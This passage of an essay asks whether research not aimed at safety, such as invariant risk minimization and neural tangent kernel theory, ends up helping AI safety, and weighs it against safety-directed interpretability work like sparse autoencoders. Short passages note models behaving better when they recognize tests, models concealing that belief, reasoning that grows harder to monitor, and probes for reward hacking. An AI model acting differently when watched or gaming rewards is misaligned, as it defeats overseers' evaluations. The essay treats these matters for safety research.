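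The empirical kernel may be most useful for predicting the effects of fine-tuning, because developers can calculate it from a model they already have. Lin cites a study by Malladi and colleagues in which regression with this kernel tracked how well language models performed after fine-tuning on several tasks. A natural next test would be to predict whether fine-tuning makes a model less honest.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

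*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* has 14 authors, including Arthur Jacot, the first author of the 2018 NTK paper, but it concludes that the NTK limit is probably not the right one to study, because features don't change in it. The paper proposes a broader science called learning mechanics, modeled on physics, which would predict average properties of networks and their training rather than prove worst-case guarantees.

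Much of this program rests on what the paper calls the Discretization Hypothesis, the idea that a real network roughly approximates an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates the air with a grid. On this view, making a network larger improves it mainly by reducing the approximation error. Nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it. The paper says it would be refuted by evidence that being finite gives networks a general benefit they couldn't get any other way.

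The paper makes several arguments that such a theory would help with safety. Governments will probably need to regulate AI, which is difficult if nobody can describe it clearly. A theory could also test assumptions that interpretability researchers make, for example that a network represents each feature as a direction in its internal activity. And if AI systems end up doing much of the research on AI, a theory people can understand would help them keep some oversight.

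Skeptics point out that theorists have been trying for decades. The paper replies that theorists can now test their ideas against far better experiments, and that major sciences usually take decades to develop. It also concedes that a theory of large language models will take considerable time, and that the near-term hope is for partial results like μP. This is a reasonable case for funding the research, but it gives safety researchers little reason to count on having a theory by the time they need one.

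The paper compares learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology. It places learning mechanics further than interpretability from psychology, where questions about deception belong. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC's first response to the paper, liked the comparison but asked whether there would ever be a formal theory of psychology. The commenter was impressed by deep learning theory, but took its failure to explain much about the most advanced language models as a sign that theorists should spend more effort on the data.

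## Algorithms meant to make models robust to distribution shift

Researchers who work on distribution shift tried to train networks that keep working when conditions change. Generalization bounds assume that conditions stay the same. Training for robustness was also more direct than the approach of infinite-width theorists, who hoped to predict what a network would do with unfamiliar inputs.

Safety researchers had asked for this kind of work. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues named robustness to distribution shift as one of five practical research problems. They gave the example of a cleaning robot that uses strategies learned in offices on a factory floor, where those strategies might be dangerous. They worried most about mistakes that come without warning.

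In the doctoral thesis *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning*, Krueger (2021) made the link to advanced AI explicit. Krueger wanted systems that generalize the way a person would, and argued that their behavior in new situations is a useful sign of whether they do. The thesis lists domain generalization, which aims to train models that work in settings not seen in training, among the research areas that could help with alignment. It also includes a domain generalization algorithm that Krueger helped develop.

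This line of research always had a clearer aim than the other three, though many of its researchers had more ordinary problems in mind.

### Cows on the beach

The best-known of these algorithms is invariant risk minimization (IRM). *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced it with a thought experiment. Cows are mostly photographed in green pastures and camels in deserts. A network can do well on such pictures by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach.

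Researchers usually shuffle all their data before training. Arjovsky and colleagues pointed out that this discards information about which patterns hold across different sources of data. For example, 80 percent of the cows in one country's photographs might stand on grass, and 90 percent in another's. The link between cows and grass differs between the countries, but cows have the same shape in both. Arjovsky's group therefore kept the data in separate groups, called environments, and looked for a rule that works equally well in all of them.

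A small example shows what "equally well" means. Let *Y* be *X*₁ plus random noise, and let *X*₂ be *Y* plus some more noise, so that *X*₁ is a cause of *Y* and *X*₂ is an effect. If *X*₁ and the noise in *Y* both have variance σ², and the noise in *X*₂ has variance 1, the best linear prediction of *Y* is

*X*₁/(σ² + 1) + σ²*X*₂/(σ² + 1).

In an environment with σ² = 10, the weights are 0.09 and 0.91. With σ² = 20 they are 0.05 and 0.95, and with σ² = 0.1 they are 0.91 and 0.09. The weights therefore change with the environment if the rule uses *X*₂, while a rule that uses only *X*₁ always has a weight of 1.

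IRM looks for a model that no environment would want to adjust. In its practical version, training minimizes

Σₑ [*R*ₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of *R*ₑ(*w*Φ) at *w* = 1)²].

Φ is the model's output, *R*ₑ is its loss in environment *e*, and *w* is a number that multiplies the output. If the slope is zero, scaling the output slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. λ sets how heavily training penalizes nonzero slopes. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization.

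Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits that they had colored red or green. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped the label of a random quarter of the images, so a model that used only the shape could be right at most 75 percent of the time. The color matched the label 80 percent of the time in one training environment, 90 percent in the other, and 10 percent in the test environment.

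In a simplified version with squared error, the label, color and shape are each +1 or −1. A rule that outputs 0.7 times the color has a total loss of 1.02 in the two training environments, compared with 1.5 for a rule that outputs 0.5 times the shape, so ordinary training selects the color rule. But the ideal multiple of the color is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, which gives slopes of 0.14 and −0.14. With λ = 100, the penalty adds 3.92 to the color rule's total and nothing to the shape rule's, because 0.5 is the ideal multiple of the shape in both environments.

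The real networks behaved as this suggests:

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Other researchers soon had trouble getting similar results. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used the original code on a different colored-digit task, and IRM did no better than ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version of IRM could fail on variants of the original task, most clearly when the color, not the digit, was the reliable signal.

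### Tuning 45,900 networks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, then ran a much larger test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared ordinary training with IRM and seven other specialized algorithms. Some of these push a network's internal features toward the same statistics in every domain (another word for environment), one gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors, and one trains on blends of examples from different domains.

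They used seven image datasets. Two contained altered digits, and the other five contained more natural pictures. PACS, for example, contains art, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of objects. The researchers hid one domain at a time, such as sketches, trained models on the others and tested them on the hidden one.

Researchers must choose settings for every algorithm, such as λ, and many earlier papers had not explained how they did so. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations for each algorithm and compared picking the best by testing on held-out pictures from the training domains, by leaving out each training domain in turn and testing on it, and by testing on the hidden test domain. They considered the third method cheating but included it for comparison. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

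| | Training domains | Leave one out | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, all datasets | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM, all datasets | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Best specialized algorithm, all datasets | 67.2% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Ordinary training, colored digits | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| IRM, colored digits | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |

No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, scoring 85.7 percent on PACS against 84.5. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed this to a larger network, randomly altered training images and careful tuning, and noted that the same changes might also improve the specialized algorithms. Krueger's thesis reports that IRM, ordinary training and the thesis's own algorithm performed about equally well on a set of such benchmarks.

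On the colored digits, IRM clearly beat ordinary training only when the researchers chose its settings by looking at the test domain. Choosing the penalty weight λ on held-out pictures from the training domains gives a small value, because color predicts the label better than shape does in those domains. The penalty is then too weak to stop the model from relying on color. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm for domain generalization is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

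### How many environments are enough?

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) asked whether IRM would work even with unlimited data. They assumed that each input mixes stable features, such as an animal's shape, with *d* features whose link to the label changes between environments, such as the background. If everything is linear, IRM finds the right classifier when there are more than *d* training environments. With *d* or fewer, the solution that best meets IRM's objective relies on the changing features.

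Suppose cow pictures average 3 for grass and 1 for sunshine in one country, and 1 and 3 in another. Camel pictures average the negatives of these values, and the noise is the same everywhere. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 4 for cows in both countries. IRM keeps the sum because using it improves accuracy and incurs no penalty. The sum then fails in a country where cows stand on bare ground under clouds. Training on a third country where cows average 1 and 1 would solve the problem, since no combination of grass and sunshine has the same average in all three. But real photographs have far more than two such features, and PACS has only four domains.

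More training environments may not be enough for nonlinear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only the stable features on almost all the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained model on all other inputs. Its penalty is close to zero, so it looks like an excellent solution. But it can be wrong almost every time in a distant new environment where the changing features have the opposite relationship to the label. Training environments that cover nearly all the conditions a model could meet would prevent this, but ordinary training should then do about as well as IRM. The same results apply to several of IRM's successors.

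This proves that such a model exists, not that training would find it. Still, a low penalty doesn't guarantee robustness far from the training data, which is where people wanted IRM to help.

### What broader data did

The 2019 paper ends with an imaginary conversation between two students in a Paris café. One remarks that ordinary training could also find a rule that works everywhere, if a perfect rule exists and the data come from many environments. Developers have since taken roughly this approach, by starting from models pretrained on enormous amounts of web data.

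One such model is CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained linear classifiers on the features of two versions of CLIP. With ordinary training, these classifiers scored 95.0 and 96.7 percent on PACS, about 10 points more than Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's network. The paper's specialized method raised the higher score only to 96.8.

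The gain is bigger on Office-Home, a dataset of pictures of household and office objects. *Rethinking Domain Adaptation and Generalization in the Era of CLIP* (2024) reports that CLIP correctly classified 80.4 percent of the art, clip art and product pictures without training on the dataset. Ordinary training had averaged 64.2 percent on the same three domains in 2020. Many researchers have changed their approach in response. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods that label every part of an image, describes a shift from learning general features to preserving those a pretrained model already has.

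It is less clear that these models can handle anything really new. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, suspected that CLIP did well on sketches and paintings because it had seen so many of them. They built a classifier to separate such pictures from natural images and ran it on a web collection of 200 million pictures. At least 7.9 percent, or about 16 million, were sketches, paintings or similar, compared with at least 0.4 percent of ImageNet. They then trained CLIP on 57 million images, all of them natural, and it did noticeably worse on sketches and paintings. An earlier study had removed near-copies of the test pictures from the training data without hurting performance much, so CLIP relied on having seen other pictures in the same style rather than on memorizing the test pictures.

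Even models trained on web data generalize poorly to some kinds of images. In *Rethinking Domain Adaptation and Generalization in the Era of CLIP*, CLIP classified only 17.7 percent of a set of quick doodles correctly. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) confirms that a diverse mix of domains in the training data is critical, but finds that CLIP still sometimes fails to generalize to certain domains.

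A company that wants to recognize products in sketches doesn't need to care why CLIP can do it, but the reason matters for safety because nobody has data from some of the most worrying conditions.

### Newer algorithms and a moving baseline

Some recent papers report gains over ordinary training. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) improves on it by 2.7 to 5.9 points on three standard datasets, with the largest gain on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs. But *What's in a Latent?* (2025) reports that ERM++, an improved version of ordinary training, beats the original by 3.7 points on Terra Incognita and 4.2 on PACS. A new algorithm that beats only the original may therefore be little better than ERM++.

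In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2020 comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks, most of them built on pretrained parts, and compared eight specialized methods with ordinary training. They also trained models directly on the target domain to see how much improvement was possible.

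| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialized method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens (video and sound) | 59.78% | 64.87% | 71.05% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons (video and sound) | 68.93% | 70.95% | 92.81% |
| Motor faults | 69.90% | 78.23% | 99.87% |
| Sentiment | 65.63% | 66.60% | 75.22% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which seems too harsh for the motor-fault task, where they used small networks instead of large pretrained ones. Choosing a method is the bigger difficulty, because the one that did best on the kitchen task did worse than ordinary training on the motor-fault task.

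### Were the benchmarks at fault?

Defenders of IRM can argue that most of these benchmarks didn't contain the problem it was designed to solve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz pointed out that in six of their seven datasets, a new domain changes how the pictures look but probably not how they relate to their labels, as when a dog is sketched instead of photographed. The exception was the colored digits, where IRM did have an advantage. They also doubted that the datasets were realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label a few cartoons. They suggested using medical images from different hospitals instead, or data from self-driving cars in different cities.

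The best evidence for this defense is *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026), which tested IRM on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. The researchers planted misleading signals in each dataset in three ways, for nine combinations in total. In the simplest, they inserted a token that matched the label 70 percent of the time in one training environment, 90 percent in the other, and never in the test. IRM beat ordinary training by 6.9 to 58.1 points in all nine cases, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on familiar data. This fits Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem fairly well, because the experiments used two environments, essentially one misleading signal at a time, and a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model.

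However, Grunenwald and colleagues had built the environments around the signal. In the earlier work on language that they review, IRM likewise helped little when researchers used natural categories such as genres as environments, and more when they designed environments to differ in a known bias. IRM has the advantage that nobody needs to mark the misleading signal in each example. But someone still has to divide the data so that the signal's strength varies, which is hard to do on purpose for a signal nobody suspects. Saliency maps had a similar weakness, since they were most useful to an engineer who already suspected the hospital tag.

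IRM needed results from the test domain to choose λ even on the colored digits, which were made for it, so the benchmarks don't explain the tuning problem. A developer who has labeled data from the new conditions could train on them instead.

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) concedes that there was limited evidence that IRM worked better than ordinary training. It gives two reasons: a single label carries very little information about which rule is right, and the original mathematical problem was so hard that researchers had to use approximations. Lopez-Paz still believes in the underlying idea. A language model would learn to say that Berlin is the capital of France if the claim appeared often enough on the web, whereas a careful person would check whether independent sources agree. Lopez-Paz proposes running such checks when a language model is in use instead of during training.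 The proposal is still a sketch and has not been tested.

### Shifts that more data may not fix

The 2025 survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* still predicts that methods for particular kinds of shift will achieve particular safety goals. But there is no good evidence that the developers of advanced models rely on IRM or related methods to keep those models safe.

The problem these algorithms were meant to solve remains. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns from real questions about pictures and tested 15 models that handle both images and text. Even the best models of the time often relied on such patterns. Further training on artificial examples helped the models with patterns they had not seen before, but made them somewhat worse overall. Newer models may do better.

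In a more serious kind of failure, the system remains skilled but doesn't do what its users intend. Krueger stresses that this can happen even when the system performs very well on benchmarks. For example, the game-playing agent trained to reach a coin may cross a new level expertly but run straight past the coin. IRM can't help if the coin is always at the end of the level during training, because it needs training environments in which the coin's position differs. If the developers think to move the coin in some levels, ordinary training will probably be enough.

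The shift from testing to real use may be the hardest to train for. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, behaved better when it recognized a test. Developers want a model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is checking, which is a kind of invariance. But they can't easily train it in situations where it thinks nobody is checking, because a capable model may recognize that any situation they set up is a test.

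## Whether safety-directed research fails less often

On their own, these failures are weak evidence against undirected research, because research aimed at safety fails too. If 90 percent of undirected lines of research failed to help safety, that would be a poor record compared with a 50 percent failure rate for safety-directed research, but a good one compared with a 95 percent rate. The four lines of research are also a biased sample, since they are well known partly because they disappointed people.

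Interpretability is a useful comparison because many of its researchers took it up for the sake of safety. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which gives the purpose as understanding models "to better plan for a future of safe AI". *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on what became the field's most popular tool, acknowledges help from the Long Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and MATS, which all support work on AI safety. Although one field can't give us a failure rate for all safety-directed research, it can show whether people who aim at safety avoid the mistakes that others made.

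### What a sparse autoencoder does

Partway through its calculations, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Single numbers on the list are often hard to interpret. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network fits in more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction. Two numbers, for example, have room for three concepts, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activations (−1, 1.74) then mean "twice the second concept". This works as long as few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions from examples. It turns the activations *a* into a much longer list of features *z*, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *a* from the directions *d*ᵢ of the active features:

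*â* = Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + a constant.

Training minimizes the error ‖*a* − *â*‖². To label a feature, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active and ask a language model what those passages have in common.

The underlying idea, sparse coding, came from outside safety research. Neuroscientists used it in 1996 to explain how cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to images. But safety researchers had ambitious plans for it. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, recalls that many people saw autoencoders as a step toward "enumerative safety", which would require an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes.

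### Features in untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, gave sparse autoencoders the kind of test that Guided Backpropagation had failed in 2018. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a language model describe each feature, and checked whether it could use the description to recognize the tokens that activated the feature.

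For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores dropped to near chance in a control where each token got fresh random noise in place of its usual numbers.

The trained and untrained models had different features. One feature in an untrained model responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about a tennis club, medical simulators or running shoes. Such a feature is easy to describe, so it can score well, but a network can tell one word from another without training. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, and some of these features also had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

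Researchers had run this check in 2023 on a single-layer model, and the scores separated the trained version from the random one. The problem became clear only in larger models.

Another test, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), used features that the researchers knew in advance. Three of four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of these features, even though they explained about 71 percent of the variance in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well, as it is trained to do, and still miss most of the features people want it to find.

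### Against simpler tools

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autoencoders improve probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations and answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. If autoencoders find real concepts, a probe that uses a few of their features should be harder to mislead than one that uses the raw activations.

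The team collected 113 such questions and imagined an engineer who trains several kinds of probe and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding autoencoder probes to the engineer's options changed the choice on 14 of the 113 questions and made average performance slightly worse. The team had expected little benefit with plenty of balanced data, so they made the job harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one answer rare, or giving up to half the examples the wrong label. Autoencoder probes still brought no meaningful improvement on average. On eight datasets where the test questions differed from the training ones, for example because they were in another language, autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

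At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a task closer to safety. They tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks that were not in the probe's training data. Linear probes beat the autoencoders here too, and did surprisingly well in absolute terms. Autoencoders did help the team find and remove spurious signals in its dataset, which may have improved the linear probes as well. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found that simpler methods could do this kind of debugging about as well. The DeepMind team decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

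Marks objected that these experiments did not test what people had claimed for autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not make probes generalize better, so the results could count against interpretability in general, in a setting where there was little reason to expect it to help. A DeepMind researcher answered that the probing result was only one of several failures, and that if autoencoders were so powerful, good uses should not be this hard to find. Both points seem right. Marks also accepted that simple baselines had weakened the evidence for some apparent successes, including one of his own. He and his colleagues had used autoencoder features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, but deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

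The linear classifier that won in both studies is decades older than AI safety as a field. Nobody invented it to catch harmful requests.

### Dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists cases in which interpretability methods produced explanations for networks with random weights. The examples come from feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, and they include methods developed for safety as well as methods developed for other purposes. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any explanation that a method produces for a system known not to contain what the explanation describes. The name comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time made so many comparisons that, by chance, it found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions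 in the pictures.

The paper's simplest remedy is to run the same analysis on *B* random networks and count how many, *r*, do at least as well as the real one. The *p*-value is then

(1 + *r*) / (*B* + 1).

With 100 random networks, the p-value can't go below 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper tested this on BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. A third experiment used a small Pythia model, whose representations of place names predict latitude and longitude. The token embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in location, and 38 percent could still be explained after random layers had scrambled them. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than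 the random ones, so in this case the model had learned something more.

Random networks don't reveal every kind of mistake, and the paper separates four:

- Estimation error means that the result would change with another sample or another random seed, or comes from running too many tests, as with the salmon.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
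- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- In a mismatch between measure and claim, the researchers measure one thing and report another. They may show, for example, that a probe can find sentiment in a layer and then say that the model uses it.

According to the paper, non-identifiability is the deepest of these problems. Suppose a network copies its input to two units, A and B, and answers "yes" if either is on. Switching off either unit changes nothing, so the other seems to be the whole mechanism. Looking for the smallest explanation doesn't help, because the two are the same size. Turning A on when the input is off rules out B as the whole mechanism, because the network answers "yes" even though B is off. The same experiment on B rules out A. In a large network, however, researchers don't know which experiments will tell the rival explanations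 apart.

These problems can arise whatever the reason for doing the research. Aiming at safety might help with the mismatch, because someone who has to catch harmful requests soon learns whether a measure is relevant to catching them. But it doesn't make an explanation unique.

### What Anthropic's team changed

According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team no longer aims mainly to explain networks completely, and now favors work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

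Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic is beginning to base production monitors on these translation tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a language model describes activations in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the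 tool did better than those without it. Kantamneni had found little use for sparse autoencoders a year earlier.

Fluent descriptions are easy to believe, but training does not directly reward them for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that sparse autoencoders taught the company a great deal but that their output is still complex.

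Probes may be another success. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* reported that there is a clear internal signal when a model earns a reward by cheating, and that probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

This one directed field therefore has a mixed record. Sparse autoencoders have not provided the complete and accurate decomposition people hoped for, and by the end of 2026 they count as a miss for that task. Translating activations into text is close to a hit, since Anthropic has begun to rely on it for monitoring and for examining models before release.

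### Does a task make failure easier to notice?

Someone who works on a method for a stated purpose can find out that it doesn't serve that purpose, so directed research might fail as often as undirected research but waste less time. Sparse autoencoders for language models became popular in 2023, and the two discouraging studies of probes appeared two years later, in 2025. Gradient saliency maps date from 2013, but the randomization test came five years later, in 2018, and the trial with unknown spurious signals came in 2022.

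These dates are weak evidence. Researchers found problems with invariant risk minimization after only a year, because they already had datasets on which to compare it with ordinary training. Having a safety purpose didn't make people test autoencoders right away. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels complain that autoencoders had been a popular topic for a year and a half, while most studies used measures such as reconstruction error and few made rigorous comparisons with standard methods. Their own first results, a few months earlier, had been more encouraging. Finding problems early seems to depend on whether somebody compares the method with a simple alternative on a real task, which researchers can do whatever their motives. Autoencoder researchers also had the 2018 test to copy, and Heap and colleagues cite it.

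When a method fails at a task, the reason isn't always clear, either. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition, which was the main reason for using sparse autoencoders. That evidence came from an old image classifier, where the units in the last layer looked like arbitrary mixtures of concepts. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the network's design make 99 to 100 percent of those units easy to interpret, with no change to its size or training data, and calls the argument a working hypothesis. If it is right, a safety-directed field spent years on a problem that was much smaller than it looked. Undirected research would also have produced an unplanned benefit for safety, because the design changes came from people who only wanted deep networks to learn better.

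To test whether researchers notice failures sooner in safety-directed work, someone could compare directed and undirected lines of research that began at about the same time and attracted similar numbers of researchers, selecting them without regard to how they turned out. For each line, they would record when somebody first named a safety task for it, when somebody first compared it with a simple alternative on that task, and when most of its researchers moved on. If the directed lines reached that comparison sooner, even among lines with equally good benchmarks, the safety aim itself probably helped. The study would also have to track lines that researchers dropped and others later revived, because abandoning a line too early can look like recognizing its failure quickly.

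## How often undirected research pays off

We can't use four disappointing lines of research to estimate how often undirected research helps safety, because a list of failures leaves out the successes. Lists of unplanned successes have the opposite bias. To estimate the rate, we need cases chosen without knowing how they turned out.

### What four misses can prove

Suppose an optimist thinks half of all promising lines of research become hits, a pessimist thinks one in twenty do, and we find the two views equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the optimist is right after we see some evidence *E*:

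P(optimist | *E*) = ½ P(*E* | optimist) / [½ P(*E* | optimist) + ½ P(*E* | pessimist)].

If we pick four research lines at random and none pays off, the optimist had given that result a probability of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 and the pessimist 0.95⁴ = 0.815. The probability that the optimist is right then falls from 50 percent to 7 percent.

Now suppose a critic searches all of machine learning for misses and shows us four. Even the optimist thinks half of all lines of research miss, so both sides expected the critic to find four. P(*E*) is therefore about 1 on either view, and the probability stays at 50 percent. Forty misses found this way would not change it either, provided the field is large enough to contain forty on both views. The same is true of ten hits found by an enthusiast who searched for them.

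The four cases show that some promising research had not paid off by 2026, but few people believe that such research always pays off eventually.

### What to count and how long to wait

A random sample would remove this bias, but someone would still have to decide what to sample. Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers describing 20 methods, and safety work comes to rely on one method, which was developed in five of the papers. The hit rate is 100 percent by field, 5 percent by method and 0.5 percent by paper. Supporters of undirected research will tend to count fields, while critics will tend to count papers. Funders should count whatever they pay for, which is usually a project lasting a few years.

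Partial successes are also hard to score. Gradient attribution failed to reveal unsuspected flaws, but researchers still use gradients in tools for studying language models. One scorer could reasonably give it half a point and another none. It is better to define several levels of success in advance and report how many lines of research reached each one.

The number of hits also depends on how long each method is given to prove useful. The linear classifiers that beat sparse autoencoders at catching harmful requests are decades older than AI safety, so anyone who gave every method ten years would have counted them as a miss. But the counting has to stop at some point. Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They record how long each patient has survived so far and use that to estimate the share who survive one year, five years and so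 on. Someone counting hits could do the same with young lines of research instead of calling them failures.

### Tracing inventions back to their sources

People in other sciences have tried to measure the payoff from undirected research since the 1960s, when the US Defense Department asked what its research spending had done for its weapons. *Project Hindsight* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a cargo plane and a navigation satellite. The teams looked for science and technology that earlier equipment for the same job had lacked, then traced each advance back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. They documented 710 events and estimated that a more thorough search would have found two to three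 times as many.

Of these events, 61 percent were directed at a specific military system. More than 85 percent of the events in technology came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. Only a handful of all the events came from undirected science. An early draft called the contribution of recent undirected science very small, but the department rewrote the passage after the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, expressed concern.

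The teams counted only work done after 1945, which put undirected research at a disadvantage. According to the project's figures, basic research aimed at an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. The teams also weighted every event equally, so the transistor counted the same as an improved part for a sea mine.

Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reported that federal officials thought the study had no direct relevance to the usefulness of basic research in general. The project's final report is almost as cautious. It says that people who knew nothing of wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids would hardly have invented the transistor, and that the teams looked only at research that had certainly been used. The study therefore can't show how much research of either kind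 was wasted.

The foundation paid for a study of its own, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (National Science Foundation, 1968), known as TRACES. It traced five innovations as far back as the 1850s: magnetic ferrites (a material for computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a technique in chemistry). The researchers classified about 70 percent of the events behind them as "nonmission" research, done for the sake of knowledge, and concluded that all five innovations originated in such research.

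The results of TRACES and Hindsight differ partly because TRACES covered a longer period. About 70 percent of its nonmission events had already happened 20 years before each innovation, compared with 38 percent of its mission-oriented events. If TRACES had gone back only 20 years, as Hindsight roughly did, nonmission research would have made up about half of all its events instead of 70 percent.

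That is still far more than a handful, and the choice of technologies probably explains much of the remaining difference. TRACES followed new inventions until they first appeared, while Hindsight followed improvements to existing kinds of weapon and kept counting events during their development. For one missile, Minuteman II, about 60 percent of the events came after development had begun, when most of the work is bound to have a definite purpose. Each TRACES team also classified its own events, without detailed common rules. Both studies reached conclusions that suited the agencies paying for them.

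### Ten advances in medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps worried that governments would apply the lessons of Hindsight to medicine, so they published their own study in 1976. According to *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003), Comroe and Dripps had physicians choose the ten most important recent advances in heart and lung medicine, such as open-heart surgery and the prevention of polio. With the help of 144 consultants, they listed 137 bodies of knowledge that the advances had required, examined about 4,000 articles and picked out 529 as essential. They classified 62 percent of these as basic research.

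People often cite the 62 percent figure in favor of undirected research, but Comroe and Dripps used "basic" for any study that tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, including studies of a particular disease. A closer measure of undirected research is the 41 percent of key articles in which the researchers showed no interest in a medical problem. Even if all of those were basic research, at least another 21 percent of the key articles must have been basic research by people who did have a medical problem in mind.

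Richard Smith, later the editor of the *British Medical Journal*, called Comroe and Dripps's study unscientific in 1987. The two had not explained how they chose the physicians, how many replied or how they counted the votes.

Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies and gave up partway through. They surveyed more than 1,700 health workers to find the leading advances, but could not find a consistent way to decide which knowledge each advance had required. One advance was giving steroids to women at risk of giving birth early, which doctors had known about for some time but adopted widely only after researchers pooled the results of several trials. The statistical method for pooling trials was therefore essential too, and if statistics is included, it is hard to decide which other fields to exclude.

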